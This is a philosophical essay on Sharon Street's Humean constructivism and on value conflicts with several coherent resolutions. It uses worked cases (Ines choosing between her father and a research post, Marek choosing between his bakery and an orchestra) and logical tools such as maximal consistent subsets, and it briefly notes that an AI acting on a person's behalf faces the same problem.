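# When a Person's Conflicting Values Have Several Coherent Resolutions: What the Person Should Value and What an AI Should Do

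## How a person's own values can conflict with no single coherent resolution

A person's values conflict when she thinks several things are worth doing but cannot do them all. Most such conflicts are small, and people get past them without much thought. In harder cases, two things that matter a great deal to her exclude each other, she could build a sensible life around either, and nothing else she believes or cares about favours one over the other. Philosophers disagree about whether there is a right answer in such cases about what she should value and do.

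Part of the disagreement is about where value comes from. Realists about value hold that some things are good, and some better than others, whatever anyone thinks of them, so a realist can tell the torn person that one of her options may simply be the better one. Other philosophers hold that what a person should value depends only on her evaluative standpoint, meaning everything she takes to be good, bad or a reason for action, taken together. If that standpoint supports two incompatible ways forward equally well, there may be no fact about which is right. Anyone who acts for her, whether a relative, a trustee or an AI system with authority to make arrangements in her name, then has to choose even though her values don't determine which option is right.

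### Street's definition of a reason

Humean constructivism, which the philosopher Sharon Street set out in a series of papers from 2008 onwards, is one of the best-developed theories that tie a person's reasons to her own standpoint. The word "constructivism" entered moral theory earlier, with lectures that John Rawls published in 1980, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011). It now covers a family of views on which truths about what people ought to do, if there are any, do not rest on facts independent of what rational agents would agree to under suitable conditions.

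Street's version of constructivism is based on coherence within one agent, whereas Rawls's is based on agreement among many. Guardo quotes her definition in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*: a fact X is a reason for an agent A to do Y when, and because, the judgment that it is one "withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of A's other judgments about reasons".

For Street, to value a thing is to take it to give one reasons, and she uses "valuing" and "judging that one has reason" interchangeably. A seminar handout, *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), calls that equation controversial and objects that "judgment" can mean either the act of judging or the thing judged. Here it means the attitude. Street distinguishes valuing from merely wanting with an example retold in a blog commentary, *Constructivism about Reasons (Part 3)* (2010). A man will die unless surgeons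 remove his diseased leg. He can want both to live and to keep the leg, but if he values his life, he has a reason to have the operation, however little he wants it. The distinction relies on a thin notion of desire, roughly a passing conscious whim, and would be harder to draw with a richer one.

Scrutiny tests whether a person's values cohere, and Street tries to derive the standards of coherence from what it is to make a judgment. Suppose a traveller says she has conclusive reason to be in Rome immediately and knows that a plane is the only way to get there, but sees no reason to board one. Street holds that she has made no judgment about Rome, rather than a bad one, just as someone without children is not a parent. Greif (2025), in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, finds two rules of this kind in Street's account. Anyone who takes herself to have conclusive reason for an end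 has a reason to take the necessary means, and nobody can take herself both to have a reason for an act and to have no reason for it. These rules are attractive because they have no moral content, so they would apply to anyone who values things, whether a saint or a torturer.

The rules are thin, but they leave room for error. Street imagines a creature that values only its own survival and comes upon a plant that it doesn't know is poisonous. The creature has a reason not to eat the plant, whatever it thinks. A second creature that values only its own death has a reason to eat it. Neither creature is wrong to value what it values, since it has no other value from which to criticise that one, but each can be wrong about what its value requires, given the facts.

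This is also why Street calls her view Humean. Christine Korsgaard, the best-known Kantian constructivist, argues that anyone who values anything must value humanity, in herself and in others, so some moral conclusions hold from every standpoint. Street denies that any substantive value holds from every standpoint. She accepts that the Roman emperor Caligula, if his values were perfectly coherent, could have conclusive reason to torture people for fun. Readers who find that intolerable have a ground for rejecting the theory. People like Ines, discussed below, face a different problem that doesn't depend on the Caligula case.

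### The case of Ines

Ines has a father who can no longer live alone, and she values caring for him herself (C). A university abroad has offered her the kind of research post she has worked towards for years, and she values taking it (R). She also values staying out of debt (D). Her father will not move and the university wants her on site, so she cannot satisfy both C and R. Paying a carer would get her father looked after, but it would not satisfy C. Either choice would satisfy D, because she could live at home on her present salary without borrowing, and the post would pay enough to live on.

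Reflection sometimes resolves conflicts like this. Street thinks that a person often has an unspoken view about how to trade one value off against another, or that one of the two values lies deeper in her outlook, and that either fact can settle the conflict. Whether depth can do so is a separate question. For now, suppose that Ines has no view about the trade-off and that C and R run equally deep.

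Korsgaard's stronger premises would not help Ines either. Korsgaard allows that people have what she calls practical identities, such as being an artist or somebody's lover, which bring their own obligations as long as the person can endorse them on principles that hold for everyone. Being a daughter and being a researcher presumably both pass this test, since Ines can respect humanity whether she stays with her father or works in a laboratory abroad.

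Describing exactly what Ines lacks requires distinguishing a pro tanto reason from an overall ought. A pro tanto reason counts in favour of an act, but other considerations can outweigh it. An overall ought is the verdict on what to do once every reason has been taken into account. *Applications in Metaethics* illustrates the difference with Street's example of Beth, who judges that she has conclusive reason to eat the bowl of chili in front of her and also conclusive reason to live a long and healthy life. The chili contains peanuts, to which she is fatally allergic, but she doesn't know they are in it. If a conclusive reason for an end always gives a conclusive reason for the necessary means, then Beth has conclusive reason both to eat the chili and not to eat it, which is a contradiction. She can, however, have one pro tanto reason to eat it and another not to without contradiction.

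Ines's reasons conflict in this second, harmless way. She has a pro tanto reason to stay and another to go, but she has not concluded both that she ought, all things considered, to stay and that she ought, all things considered, to go. Levy's *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* describes a person in that stranger state when choosing between soup and salad for lunch, and on Street's account such a person has failed to make a genuine judgment either way. Ines values two things that exclude each other, as people do, and wants to know which to choose.

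### Why asking what her values entail fails

The obvious way to reach a verdict from a person's standpoint is to ask what follows from it. Street often describes her view this way, and Schwartz and Velasco (2018) try to make the idea precise in *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism*. They use Ann, another of Street's characters, who values counting blades of grass above all else and sees no reason to buy a calculator.

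They first argue that when Ann deliberates, she thinks about grass and calculators, not about herself or her reasons. She plans to count blades of grass and believes she needs a calculator for it, so she plans to buy one. "Ann ought to buy a calculator" is a comment on this reasoning, not a step in it. It means that her conclusion follows, just as "these premises entail B" is a comment on an argument and not one of its lines.

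They use this to define "ought". All of a person's plans and beliefs form one set. The set practically entails an act if the person performs that act in every possible world (a complete way things might go) in which her beliefs are true and she carries out all her plans. A person ought to do something just when her set practically entails it. Ann ought to buy a calculator because there is no world in which she counts her grass, needs a calculator to do it, and goes without one. This is true whatever she thinks she ought to do, just as what follows from a mathematician's axioms doesn't depend on the mathematician's opinion.

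Ines plans to care for her father herself, to take the post, and to stay out of debt. She also believes that she can't both care for him herself and take the post. There are eight combinations of carrying out or not carrying out these three plans. Her belief rules out the two in which she both cares for him and takes the post, and in each of the other six at least one plan fails. So if her belief is true, she can't carry out all three plans.

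The definition fails if no world meets the condition, because any claim about every member of an empty collection is true. Ines would care for her father in every world that meets the condition, and she would also abandon him in every such world, so the definition implies that she ought to do both. It likewise implies that she ought to take the post, turn it down, and do anything else. Schwartz and Velasco do not draw this consequence, but it follows directly from their definition because they model practical entailment on ordinary logical entailment, in which anything follows from a contradiction.

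A defender might object that the set misdescribes Ines. Schwartz and Velasco fill their sets with plans, and a sensible person does not plan to do two things that she knows to be incompatible. Ines values both and so far plans neither. The objection is fair, but accepting it has an equally bad result. If only settled plans belong in the set, hers contains the plan to stay out of debt and nothing about her father or the post. It would not even follow that she should do one or the other, and a theory on which her reasons depend on what she values would leave out the two things she values most. Schwartz and Velasco also describe an ought as resting on a person's "evaluative attitudes", which suggests that values do belong in the set.

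They sketch two other ways to understand entailment that both avoid the explosion. Under the first, which is based on rules, an act follows if the person can reach it from her set by valid steps of practical reasoning, such as the step from an end to its necessary means. No such step leads from Ines's plans to the racecourse. But "to care for my father myself" is already in her set, and the means-ends step leads from "to take the post" to "to leave his care to others", since she cannot take the post without doing so. Ines therefore both ought and ought not to care for him, which is Beth's contradiction again.

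Schwartz and Velasco's other alternative ranks options. Someone who wants to be in Amarillo, Texas, could walk, take a bus or drive, so her wish doesn't strictly require any one of these, yet it still seems right to tell her that she ought to drive. Schwartz and Velasco therefore suppose a function that ranks options, for example by how many of the person's strong values each one satisfies. The person ought to do whatever all the top-ranked options have in common. Ines has two top options, staying solvent at home and staying solvent abroad, and each satisfies two of her three values. When options tie, Schwartz and Velasco note, neither is required, but doing one or the other is. So Ines ought to either care or go.

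That result is sensible, but the way it comes about is unsatisfying. The account leaves the ranking function largely unspecified, requiring only that some rough ranking be implicit in deliberation and that it not depend on the values it ranks. Yet the outcome of a hard case depends entirely on what that function is. Counting values is one candidate, but it makes Ines's choice an exact tie, and her story doesn't justify that conclusion.

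### Keeping the largest consistent parts

Logicians met the same difficulty with beliefs and other statements, and they have a way to handle it that involves no counting. A historian whose two witnesses contradict each other on one point asks what she can still infer, rather than concluding that everything is true. *On inference from inconsistent premisses* (Rescher and Manor, 1970) gave a general method for doing this, and conflicting reports were among its intended uses.

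Rescher and Manor's method breaks an inconsistent set of statements into its maximal consistent subsets. A subset is consistent if all its members can be true together, and maximal if adding any other member of the original set would make it inconsistent. An extension of the method to plans counts a set of plans as consistent if the person can carry them all out together.

Ines has two such subsets, {C, D} and {R, D}. The set {D} is consistent but not maximal, since she could add either C or R to it, and {C, R, D} is not consistent. Each of the two subsets is a coherent resolution of her conflict, meaning a way of dropping, ranking or weighting her clashing values so that she can act on what remains. The method covers only dropping, so it cannot represent a compromise that gives some weight to each value, such as caring for her father for a year and then leaving, unless the compromise is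 itself among the things she values.

The facts have to stay fixed when taking the subsets. Ines's set included both plans and the belief that C and R exclude each other. If that belief could be dropped too, there would be a third maximal subset, {C, R, D}, which is consistent only because it leaves out the fact that she cannot be in two countries at once. People do sometimes deal with conflicts by ignoring such facts, but that does not resolve them.

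Rescher and Manor then distinguish several senses in which something can follow from the original set. A weak consequence follows from at least one maximal consistent subset. An inevitable consequence follows from all of them. This second sense can be called the cautious reading, because it includes only what every resolution supports. The two readings differ for Ines as follows.

| What Ines ought to do | Follows from {C, D} | Follows from {R, D} | Weak reading | Cautious reading |
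|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out of debt | yes | yes | true | true |
| Care for her father or take the post | yes | yes | true | true |
| Care for her father | yes | no | true | not true |
| Take the post | no | yes | true | not true |
| Do neither | no | no | not true | not true |

On the weak reading, Ines ought to care for her father and ought to take the post, though she cannot do both. Rescher and Manor find weak consequence too broad because it can include propositions that contradict each other. On the cautious reading, she ought to do something only if both resolutions support it. She therefore ought to stay out of debt, and she ought either to care for her father or to take the post. But it is not true that she ought to care for him, nor that she ought to take the post.

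The cautious list is short, but it counts against a third course, in which Ines stays where she is, hires a carer and turns the post down. That course might spare her a painful choice, but it is the one outcome that both of her resolutions exclude.

Rescher and Manor also object that the cautious reading is too narrow to capture the whole content of an inconsistent set. They prefer a middle way, which uses some criterion to select the better maximal subsets and then accepts what follows from each of them. Depth or strength of valuing, if it could favour {C, D} over {R, D}, would be such a criterion. But their objection is weak in Ines's case, because if nothing in her standpoint favours one resolution, the cautious reading omits nothing by leaving the choice open.

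*A Strengthening of the Rescher–Manor Consequence Relations* (Batens, 2003) lists five consequence relations built from maximal consistent subsets, three of which give consistent results whatever the premises. One could be even more cautious and reason only from the values that appear in every subset. For Ines, that leaves only D and excludes "care or go". This seems too strict, because both of her resolutions imply that she should do one of the two things she cares most about. Ignoring this shared conclusion because they reach it differently would discard something she plainly accepts.

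The results depend on how one lists Ines's values. Suppose she cares about debt only because it would put her father's house at risk. Then her list has two entries, "care for him and stay out of debt" and "take the post", and each forms a subset on its own. Staying out of debt now follows from only one of these subsets, so it drops off the cautious list. This is the right result, since solvency would not matter to her apart from the life at home, but it means that somebody must work out what she values for its own sake before applying the logic.

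The results depend just as much on the facts. If Ines could look after her father by flying home every week on borrowed money, any two of her three values would be compatible, but not all three. There would be three maximal subsets, {C, R}, {C, D} and {R, D}. The cautious reading would then require her to honour at least two of the three values, but would no longer require her to stay out of debt.

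Ines still has pro tanto reasons for both options. Schwartz and Velasco give a separate, much weaker account of having a reason, on which a person has a reason to do something if doing it makes a state of affairs she values more probable. A traveller who wants to reach Amarillo has a reason to walk north if doing so brings her even slightly closer. Staying at home makes it more likely that Ines cares for her father herself, and accepting the offer makes it more likely that she does the research, so she has a reason for each whether or not she can do both. Levy doubts that a constructivist can infer a reason for either dish from "you ought to have the soup or the salad". Ines does not need that inference, because her reasons come from valuing C and valuing R.

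### Indeterminacy, ties, ignorance and disagreement

A question is indeterminate when no fact answers it. Indeterminacy is easy to confuse with situations that feel much the same to the person in them, and the cautious reading alone does not distinguish the two.

If Ines's two options were exactly tied, it would likewise be true that she ought to do one or the other and that neither in particular is required. But in a tie, it is a fact that the options are equally good by her own values, so "Ines ought to stay" and "Ines ought to go" are both false, and she may do either. In the indeterminate case, "Ines ought to stay" is true on one resolution of her values and false on the other, and nothing in her standpoint determines which resolution to use.

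A small improvement to one option shows the difference. Suppose the town abroad has a choir that Ines would enjoy singing in. If her options had been exactly equal, the choir would make going better, and she ought to go. Counting values gives the same result, since going satisfies three and staying satisfies two. But the maximal consistent subsets become {C, D} and {R, D, singing in the choir}. Neither contains the other, so the cautious reading is as undecided as before. That seems much truer to the case, because a choir would not settle the question for someone torn between her father and her life's work.

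Ignorance is the most common reason a conflict only seems to have no single coherent resolution. The university might hold the post open for a year if Ines asked, or her father's doctors might expect a recovery that nobody has mentioned to her. She may then be wrong that C and R exclude each other, and her perplexity would come from a missing fact. According to *Constructivism about Reasons (Part 3)*, Street is wary of declaring that a person faces a real dilemma because she suspects that many supposed dilemmas come from a lack of knowledge.

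A person can also be ignorant of her own values. Street's example is a smoker, Alex, who gives his future health little weight although he has strong plans for his seventies that depend on it. By the standards of his other values he underrates his health, and a friend who knew him well might see this before he did. Greif doubts that constructivism can support this diagnosis. If Alex hears all this, says "To hell with it!" and goes on smoking, it is unclear what would show that he still underrates his health rather than caring less about it now. This objection has force against claims that a person has misread her own values but, as Greif accepts, not against claims of plain factual error, so ignorance can be distinguished from indeterminacy at least in those cases.

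Where the boundary holds, we could in principle find it by giving Ines every relevant fact and a complete and accurate view of what she values. If her trouble was ignorance, she will then be able to rule out one of the resolutions, or she will find that C and R are compatible. If both resolutions remain, she has nothing left to discover. Before she has this information, a friend might tell her that there is a sixty per cent chance that she ought to stay. Once she has it and both resolutions remain, the same claim would be puzzling, because there would be no unknown answer for the probability to describe.

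Disagreement between people differs from all of these. Suppose Ines's brother insists that she should stay. On Street's definition, a claim about someone's reasons is judged from that person's standpoint, not the speaker's, so whether he is right depends on Ines's values. He may be devoted to their father and have no career to lose, and it may be determinate that he himself ought to stay, but that would show nothing about what she ought to do. If her case is indeterminate, he is mistaken to insist, and so is the colleague who insists that she should go.

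Rawls wanted constructivism for a problem between people, in which citizens hold different and partly incommensurable moral views but still have to act together. Each citizen may know exactly what follows from their own convictions, but they lack a common procedure. Ines's conflict is among her own values, so she would still have two resolutions to choose between if nobody else had any opinion about her life.

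## The view that deeper or stronger values settle the conflict

The case of Ines assumes that her two values are equally deep and that she has no view about how to trade them off. Few real people are in that position. A philosopher who thinks a person's reasons follow from her own values can therefore argue that apparent indeterminacy nearly always disappears once someone looks at those values closely enough.

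The argument relies on people having many closely connected values. Caring for her father matters to Ines partly because of what she thinks she owes her family, how she wants to remember him and where she feels at home. The research post matters because of her friendships with colleagues, her sense of what she does well and her wish for years of work to lead to something. The two values would have exactly the same standing only if all these connections balanced, which would be a remarkable coincidence. If Ines can't tell which value has the higher standing, it is more likely that she hasn't finished looking than that the two are equal.

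### Unspoken judgments about trade-offs

Street's paper "Constructivism about Reasons" (2008) describes two ways to look further. The first, as *Constructivism about Reasons (Part 3)* summarises it, is to consult the person's judgments about trade-offs, which are often implicit. Someone who values both honesty and kindness may never have ranked them. But she tells a friend that his business plan will fail and doesn't tell him that he sings flat. Her conduct shows that she puts honesty first when the friend has a lot to lose, and she would probably agree if somebody pointed this out.

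Questions can bring out judgments of this kind. Suppose Ines's post would last five years. She could ask herself whether she would go for three months, or for twenty years. If she would certainly go for three months and certainly not for twenty years, her values do contain a trade-off between her father and her work, and it may already give an answer for five years. But she may also have no answer for five years, because firm views about very short and very long posts don't guarantee one about the lengths in between.

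These judgments differ from the judgment about means that, for Street, is implicit in any judgment about an end. The two values do not imply a particular trade-off, since nobody can work out from "caring for him matters" and "the research matters" how much of one is worth how much of the other. The trade-off has to be a further fact about the person, visible in what she does or would say on reflection. Street's first strategy works when there is such a fact about the person.

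### Beth's chili and the deeper value

The second strategy is to side with the value that is more deeply the person's own. Street applies it to Beth, whose judgments in favour of eating the chili and of living a long life clash because the chili contains peanuts she doesn't know about. In Levy's account of the example, one judgment is more deeply a person's own than another if it supports, and is supported by, many other things she takes herself to have reason to do.

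Beth's judgment about the chili depends on her being hungry and liking chili, and almost nothing else depends on it. Her judgment about a long life supports nearly everything she plans beyond this afternoon, and those plans support it in turn, because she has to be alive to carry them out. She would lose most of her other plans if she gave up the long life, but only a lunch if she gave up the chili. So the judgment about her life prevails, which implies that she ought not to eat the chili, even though she is about to eat it and sees nothing wrong with it.

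Depth in this sense differs from strength of feeling. Beth may want the chili badly at noon and not think about her old age at all. The verdict also depends on her having plans beyond lunch, as most people do. If she had none, her judgment about a long life would support nothing, and the test might favour the chili.

Beth's case complicates Street's warning that many apparent dilemmas come from a lack of knowledge, because Beth's ignorance hides a real conflict. Learning more facts can reveal conflicts as well as remove them. The warning is still good advice, because people should check the facts that might answer a question before concluding that it has no answer.

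It is less clear why a person should keep the deeper value. A reader who commented on *Constructivism about Reasons (Part 3)* pointed out that when two judgments conflict, logic doesn't determine which one to give up. A scientist whose hypothesis conflicts with the data sometimes keeps the hypothesis and revises another part of the theory. The blog's author replied with the example of Mark, a surgeon who has devoted his life to helping the sick. Someone offers him a large sum to botch an operation, with little legal risk. All his earlier judgments support refusing, but he could also treat the offer as a chance to discard those judgments and live differently. The author found little to say against this except that it requires a more fundamental overhaul of Mark's values, which he thought was "not a negligible reason against it".

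On this reply, the deeper value wins because giving it up would force more changes elsewhere. This explains the cases of Beth and Mark well, but it favours the values a person has held longest. Suppose a woman has planned for twenty years to sail around the world and had a baby last month. The plan has shaped her savings, friendships and choice of job, while her love for the child has had only four weeks to shape anything. By this test, the voyage is the deeper value, but few people would advise her on that basis. A defender can answer that the child will soon matter to everything she does, but that appeals to her future values, and the test was supposed to use her current ones.

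Levy objects instead that depth cannot help when a person holds both judgments about equally and fairly weakly, as she might when choosing between soup and salad at lunch. Little depends on that choice, but because the test compares the two values with each other, it also gives no answer when both are central to a person's life. If Ines's care for her father and her research both support most of the rest of what she does, neither is deeper.

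### Wise judgment

Other constructivists have tried to say more about how a person gets from many competing values to one verdict. Tiberius (2012) argues in *Constructivism and Wise Judgment* that a person has most reason, all things considered, to do what she would judge she has reason to do if she were judging wisely.

Tiberius starts her account of wisdom from psychological research on what ordinary people mean by the word, rather than treating wisdom as a mysterious power to see the right answer. The research suggests that they mean deep understanding, a capacity for reflection, skill at solving problems, and the motivation to decide well and help others do so. She then revises this picture using philosophical argument and evidence about how people make decisions. The resulting norms include overcoming one's biases, being humble about what one knows, being open to other people and to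 experience, having empathy, and reflecting on one's reasons to an appropriate degree.

The last norm matters for Street's first strategy. Tiberius cites research suggesting that people who reflect on their reasons just before choosing tend to be less satisfied with the choice later. She infers that a wise person might do better to think about her values when no decision is pressing and to trust her gut when one is. If so, a person who asks herself, the night before a deadline, how much her father matters may get a distorted answer, and the questioning might create an apparent tie.

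Tiberius's example is Professor Smith, who is deciding whether to become director of a research centre at her university. Smith has learned from other people's reactions that she is unusually organised and does well with responsibility. She can see that her family's worries about her time are legitimate and reflect values she shares, while her colleagues' complaints are rather selfish. She doesn't secretly long to do something else. This makes the decision easier because it removes one set of considerations and gives her good reason to expect to do the job well.

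But Tiberius doesn't say which option Smith should choose. She says that whatever Smith decides, insofar as Smith is wise, her judgment will be warranted and she will have all-in reason to act on it. If Smith could reason equally wisely from her values to accepting the post or to refusing it, either judgment would be warranted on this theory, but the theory wouldn't help her reach one.

Tiberius accepts that some indeterminacy remains, mainly because two people who both judge wisely may start from different commitments and never agree. She answers that this needn't undermine the authority of either person's judgment, because neither has reason to reject the conclusions of a wise judge who shares her commitments. This is a good answer for disagreement between people, but it doesn't apply to a conflict within one person. Both of Ines's resolutions start from her own commitments, so a wise judge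 who shared those commitments could arrive at either.

### Counting values and adding up their strengths

Perhaps, then, the verdict should depend on which resolution is more coherent. Maclure (2020), in *Context, Intersubjectivism, and Value*, supports Humean constructivism but criticizes Street for being vague about how coherence works. He uses reflective equilibrium to explain this, a method associated with Rawls in which a person adjusts her general principles and particular judgments until they support one another. For example, Maclure thinks that people who already accept both a patient's right to refuse life-saving treatment and the sedation of dying patients until death would be inconsistent if they denied help in dying to competent patients with serious incurable diseases. Where principles still clash, he looks for the answer that best fits a well-supported subset of a person's judgments,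 with "minimal infringement" on the others she holds dear.

Minimal infringement could mean several things, and an example shows why this matters. Marek runs a bakery in a small town and plays the viola, and a touring orchestra has offered him a place. He has eight relevant values. An interviewer asks how strongly he holds each and scores the answers out of ten. Whether he stays or joins the orchestra, he can keep fit (4), pay off his loans (3) and read novels in Italian (2). If he stays, he can also keep the bakery open (4), coach the town's youth football team (4) and see his old friends every week (3). If he goes, he can also play music at the highest level he can reach (8) and see the world (7). The bakery resolution (A) keeps six values whose strengths sum to 20, and the orchestra resolution (B) keeps five whose strengths sum to 24.

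Comparing what Marek would lose doesn't settle whether he should stay or go. Staying (A) sacrifices two values with a combined strength of 15, and going (B) sacrifices three with a combined strength of 11. He should stay if the smallest infringement is the one that sacrifices the fewest values, and go if it is the one that sacrifices the least combined strength.

One could instead compare only the strongest value that each life keeps, or count the connections between the values it keeps, as Street's test of depth suggests. A keeps two connections, because the bakery pays for the team's kit and is where Marek's friends meet. B keeps only one, because playing in the orchestra is how he would see the world.

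| Measure | A: bakery | B: orchestra | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of values kept | 6 | 5 | A |
| Sum of strengths | 20 | 24 | B |
| Sum of strengths, second interviewer | 20 | 19.5 | A |
| Strongest value kept | 4 | 8 | B |
| Links between values kept | 2 | 1 | A |

A defender could reject the first measure, because the number of values depends on how one lists them. If "seeing the world" were split into "seeing Asia" and "seeing South America", B would also keep six values. Adding up strengths seems less arbitrary, since splitting a value could split its strength too.

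But the result depends on how the strengths are assigned. Suppose a second interviewer hears Marek give the same answers in the same order of importance, but scores music 5.5 and travel 5 and leaves the other scores unchanged. B's total falls to 19.5, and A now wins. Both interviewers have reported Marek's ranking correctly. To decide between their scores, one would have to know whether music matters twice as much to him as the bakery or only somewhat more, which means knowing how much of one he would give up for the other. If Marek has made enough of these judgments about trade-offs, Street's first strategy already settles his case without any adding. If he hasn't, there are no correct strengths to add.

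### What could choose the measure

Schwartz and Velasco need a ranking function when a person's plans leave several options open. The same question arises for this function, because something has to determine how it ranks the options. On Humean constructivism, this can only be something in Marek's standpoint. The philosopher Walden describes two elements in Street's picture of a person. One is "practical reason as such", the general capacity to deliberate that every agent shares, and the other is the particular set of values that this person happens to have.

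Practical reason by itself gives little help. Its rules concern combinations of attitudes. *Coherence and Incoherence*, by Fogal and Risberg, opens with examples such as preferring strawberries to apples, apples to cherries, and strawberries to cherries, or intending to go for a run, believing that this requires getting out of bed, and intending to get out of bed. Marek would break such rules if he decided to join the orchestra but refused to leave town. Both ways of resolving his conflict follow the rules, so the rules don't determine which is better.

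That leaves his particular values, and some people have values about how to resolve conflicts. Marek may believe that a person should give himself to what he loves most, even if he must give up much else. If he believes this firmly and has no competing view, that belief determines which measure to use, and he should join the orchestra. This isn't circular or arbitrary, since the rule is as much his own as his love of music.

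Suppose a person believes that a good life centers on what he cares about most (Focus), but also that a good life has room for many things (Breadth). He holds Focus with a strength of 7 and Breadth with a strength of 5, but four of his other values support Breadth and only two support Focus. Each way of choosing between the beliefs then selects the one that recommends it. Going by strength selects Focus, which recommends going by strength, and counting the supporting values selects Breadth, which recommends counting.

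Treating these beliefs as two more values on the list doesn't help. With Breadth added, A keeps seven values with a total strength of 25, and with Focus added, B keeps six with a total strength of 31, so A still keeps more values and B still has the greater total strength. Marek could look for a third-level value about how to choose between Focus and Breadth. If he has exactly one, the search ends there, but he may have none, or two.

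A more ambitious constructivist might say that people construct the standard of coherence itself. Yonatan Shemmer's chapter "Constructing Coherence" (2012) distinguishes local constructivism, on which people construct only some of their norms, from global constructivism, on which they construct all of them. Tiberius borrows this distinction and Shemmer's term "Neurathian", which refers to the philosopher Otto Neurath's image of sailors who must repair their ship at sea. Neurathian constructivists begin with the norms they already have and use some of them to revise others. If the norms for measuring coherence can also be revised, Marek can improve his idea of a well-ordered life. He might find, for instance, that Breadth was only an excuse for putting off decisions. But he might also end up with two improved standards that still conflict.

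The problem could even lie in the concept of coherence itself. In *The Fragmentation of Authoritative Normativity*, McPherson and Plunkett (2024) examine, without endorsing, a hypothesis they call Discord. It says that there are several equally good candidates for what it means for a norm to be authoritative, and that the norms these candidates pick out can conflict. Similarly, "most coherent" might have several equally good meanings, and Marek's two resolutions might each satisfy a different one. In that case, knowing everything about Marek would still leave the question open.

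This weakens the argument from coincidence. An exact balance between two values would be a remarkable coincidence if there were one scale on which to weigh them. But if there are several scales and nothing in the person's standpoint selects one, a disagreement between two scales is enough to leave the conflict unsettled, even if the values don't balance on any scale. Marek's resolutions do not tie on any measure in the table.

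### Which conflicts the view settles

The view settles a conflict when every reasonable measure of depth or strength agrees. Beth's long life outweighs her lunch whether one counts the plans at stake, adds up how much they matter to her or traces the connections between them, so nobody has to decide which measure is correct. The view also settles a conflict when the person has a trade-off judgment that covers the case, or a single firm view about how to resolve such conflicts.

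Learning more facts can make the measures agree. Suppose Marek learns that his cousin would gladly run the bakery and that the football season falls within the orchestra's summer break. If he cares that the bakery stays open and not that he runs it himself, then by joining the orchestra he keeps seven of his eight values, with a total strength of 32, and gives up only the weekly evenings with his friends. Joining preserves as many links between his values as staying does, and it does better on every other measure in the table. This supports Street's suspicion about apparent dilemmas, because Marek's conflict seemed impossible to resolve until he learned these facts.

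Without such news, the view leaves both Marek's and Ines's conflicts open. Street's third strategy, for the conflicts that remain, is to accept that the dilemma is real. There may not be many of these conflicts, but they are most likely to arise in large, unrepeated choices, because people acquire judgments about trade-offs largely by facing similar choices again and again, such as whether to work late or go home for dinner. Few people choose more than once between a parent's last years and the work they have prepared for all their lives.

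## The view that there is no fact about what the person should value

Street's third strategy is for conflicts that her first two leave open. Street would accept that there is no answer to whether Ines should stay or go, so Ines hasn't overlooked one and a wiser adviser couldn't find one.

Street is reluctant to use this strategy, with good reason. A single trade-off judgment that covers the case is enough to show that a question has an answer, but to show that it has none, Ines would have to rule out every fact and every value of hers that might supply one. She can almost never be sure that she has checked them all.

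### Why a gap in the standpoint would be a gap in the facts

On Humean constructivism, what Ines should do depends only on her evaluative standpoint and the ordinary facts. If those together favour neither option, nothing else can make one of them right. A constructivist therefore can't tell Ines, as a realist might, that she just hasn't recognised the better option yet.

Fiction has similar cases. If a novelist never mentions whether the detective has a sister, and nothing in the story implies an answer, there is no fact for readers to discover, because facts about the detective depend entirely on the story.

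Greif also explains Street's theory using Rawls's idea of pure procedural justice. When people make a series of fair bets, no independent standard determines how much money each should have at the end. Whatever they end up with is fair because the bets were fair. In Street's theory, the procedure is scrutiny of a person's values in light of the facts, and its result is what she has reason to do. The result can't be wrong, because being the result of the procedure is what makes an answer right. But if the procedure gives no result, there is no right answer, just as a bet on a coin toss has no rightful winner if the coin lands on its edge and the players have no rule for that.

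But Street's definition of a reason, read strictly, seems to leave no room for gaps. The judgment that Ines has conclusive reason to stay either withstands scrutiny from her other judgments or it doesn't, and it doesn't if nothing in her standpoint supports it over its rival. It would then be false that she ought to stay and, for the same reason, false that she ought to go. Her question would still have an answer, though not the kind she was hoping for, because she would be free to do either, just as in a tie.

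There is a real gap only if scrutiny itself gives more than one result. Greif shows how this could happen with Joe, who values both a long, healthy life and the enjoyment of smoking. If Joe starts from his health, he concludes that he shouldn't smoke, but if he starts from smoking, he concludes that a long life needn't concern him. Street thinks there is a correct order for this scrutiny, which begins with the values he holds most strongly. But on Greif's reading, she also thinks that if the result depended on an arbitrary order, there would be no fact about Joe's reasons.

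That describes Ines well. If she starts from her father's care, she should turn the post down, and if she starts from the post, she should leave his care to others. Neither value is deeper, so neither starting point is the correct one. The judgment that Ines ought to stay withstands scrutiny when she starts from her father's care but not when she starts from the post. In a tie, it would fail in both orders. The third strategy therefore needs a claim about scrutiny as well as a claim about where values come from. Someone can accept everything else in Street's theory and still deny that there are gaps if they think that scrutiny always has one correct order, or that a judgment must survive every order to be true.

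The strategy also leaves the person without the verdict they wanted. Barros (2019), in *Constructing Ourselves as Moral Agents*, defends an amended version of Street's theory and suspects that people insist more on a definite answer to what they ought to do than on an answer that holds for everyone. He treats this as an empirical matter that the evidence he considers doesn't settle. If he is right, ordinary people are less troubled by the most often criticized feature of Humean constructivism, its acceptance that Caligula's reasons may differ from everyone else's, than by the possibility that there is no answer to what they themselves ought to do.

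Knowing that there is no answer would still help Ines somewhat, because she could stop looking for one and wouldn't have to fear that she had missed it. How she should then choose is a separate question.

### Levy's diner

In *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy*, Yair Levy argues that Street's theory can leave a person with no reasons at all, which would be worse than failing to settle what the person should value.

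Levy's example is a woman at a café who judges that she ought to have something for lunch. The café offers soup and salad, and she knows she can't have both. She judges that she ought, all things considered, to have the soup rather than the salad, and also that she ought, all things considered, to have the salad rather than the soup. Levy stresses that she holds both judgments at once in full awareness, rather than wavering or trying out each before settling on one. She is therefore deeply confused.

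On Street's account, someone this confused hasn't really made either judgment. Levy is willing to accept that, but it causes a problem when combined with the claim that reasons depend on judgments. The soup and the salad are both nice, filling and cheap, but on Street's view these features give the diner reasons only if she takes them to, and Levy stipulates that she doesn't. Her only judgments about the dishes are the contradictory pair, and those don't count. So she has no reason to have either dish. Most people would say instead that she has some reason to have each and is mistaken in thinking that either reason is conclusive.

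Levy calls this an odd kind of indeterminacy, and it differs from the kind that affects Ines. If he is right about what the theory implies, it is a determinate fact that the diner has no reason to order the soup.

The obvious defence is that the diner has made smaller judgments in reaching the larger ones, since anyone who thinks she ought to have the soup presumably thinks there is some reason to have it. Levy replies that only a genuine judgment implies that she has made others. If she hasn't really judged that she ought to have the soup, she hasn't judged whatever would follow from that either.

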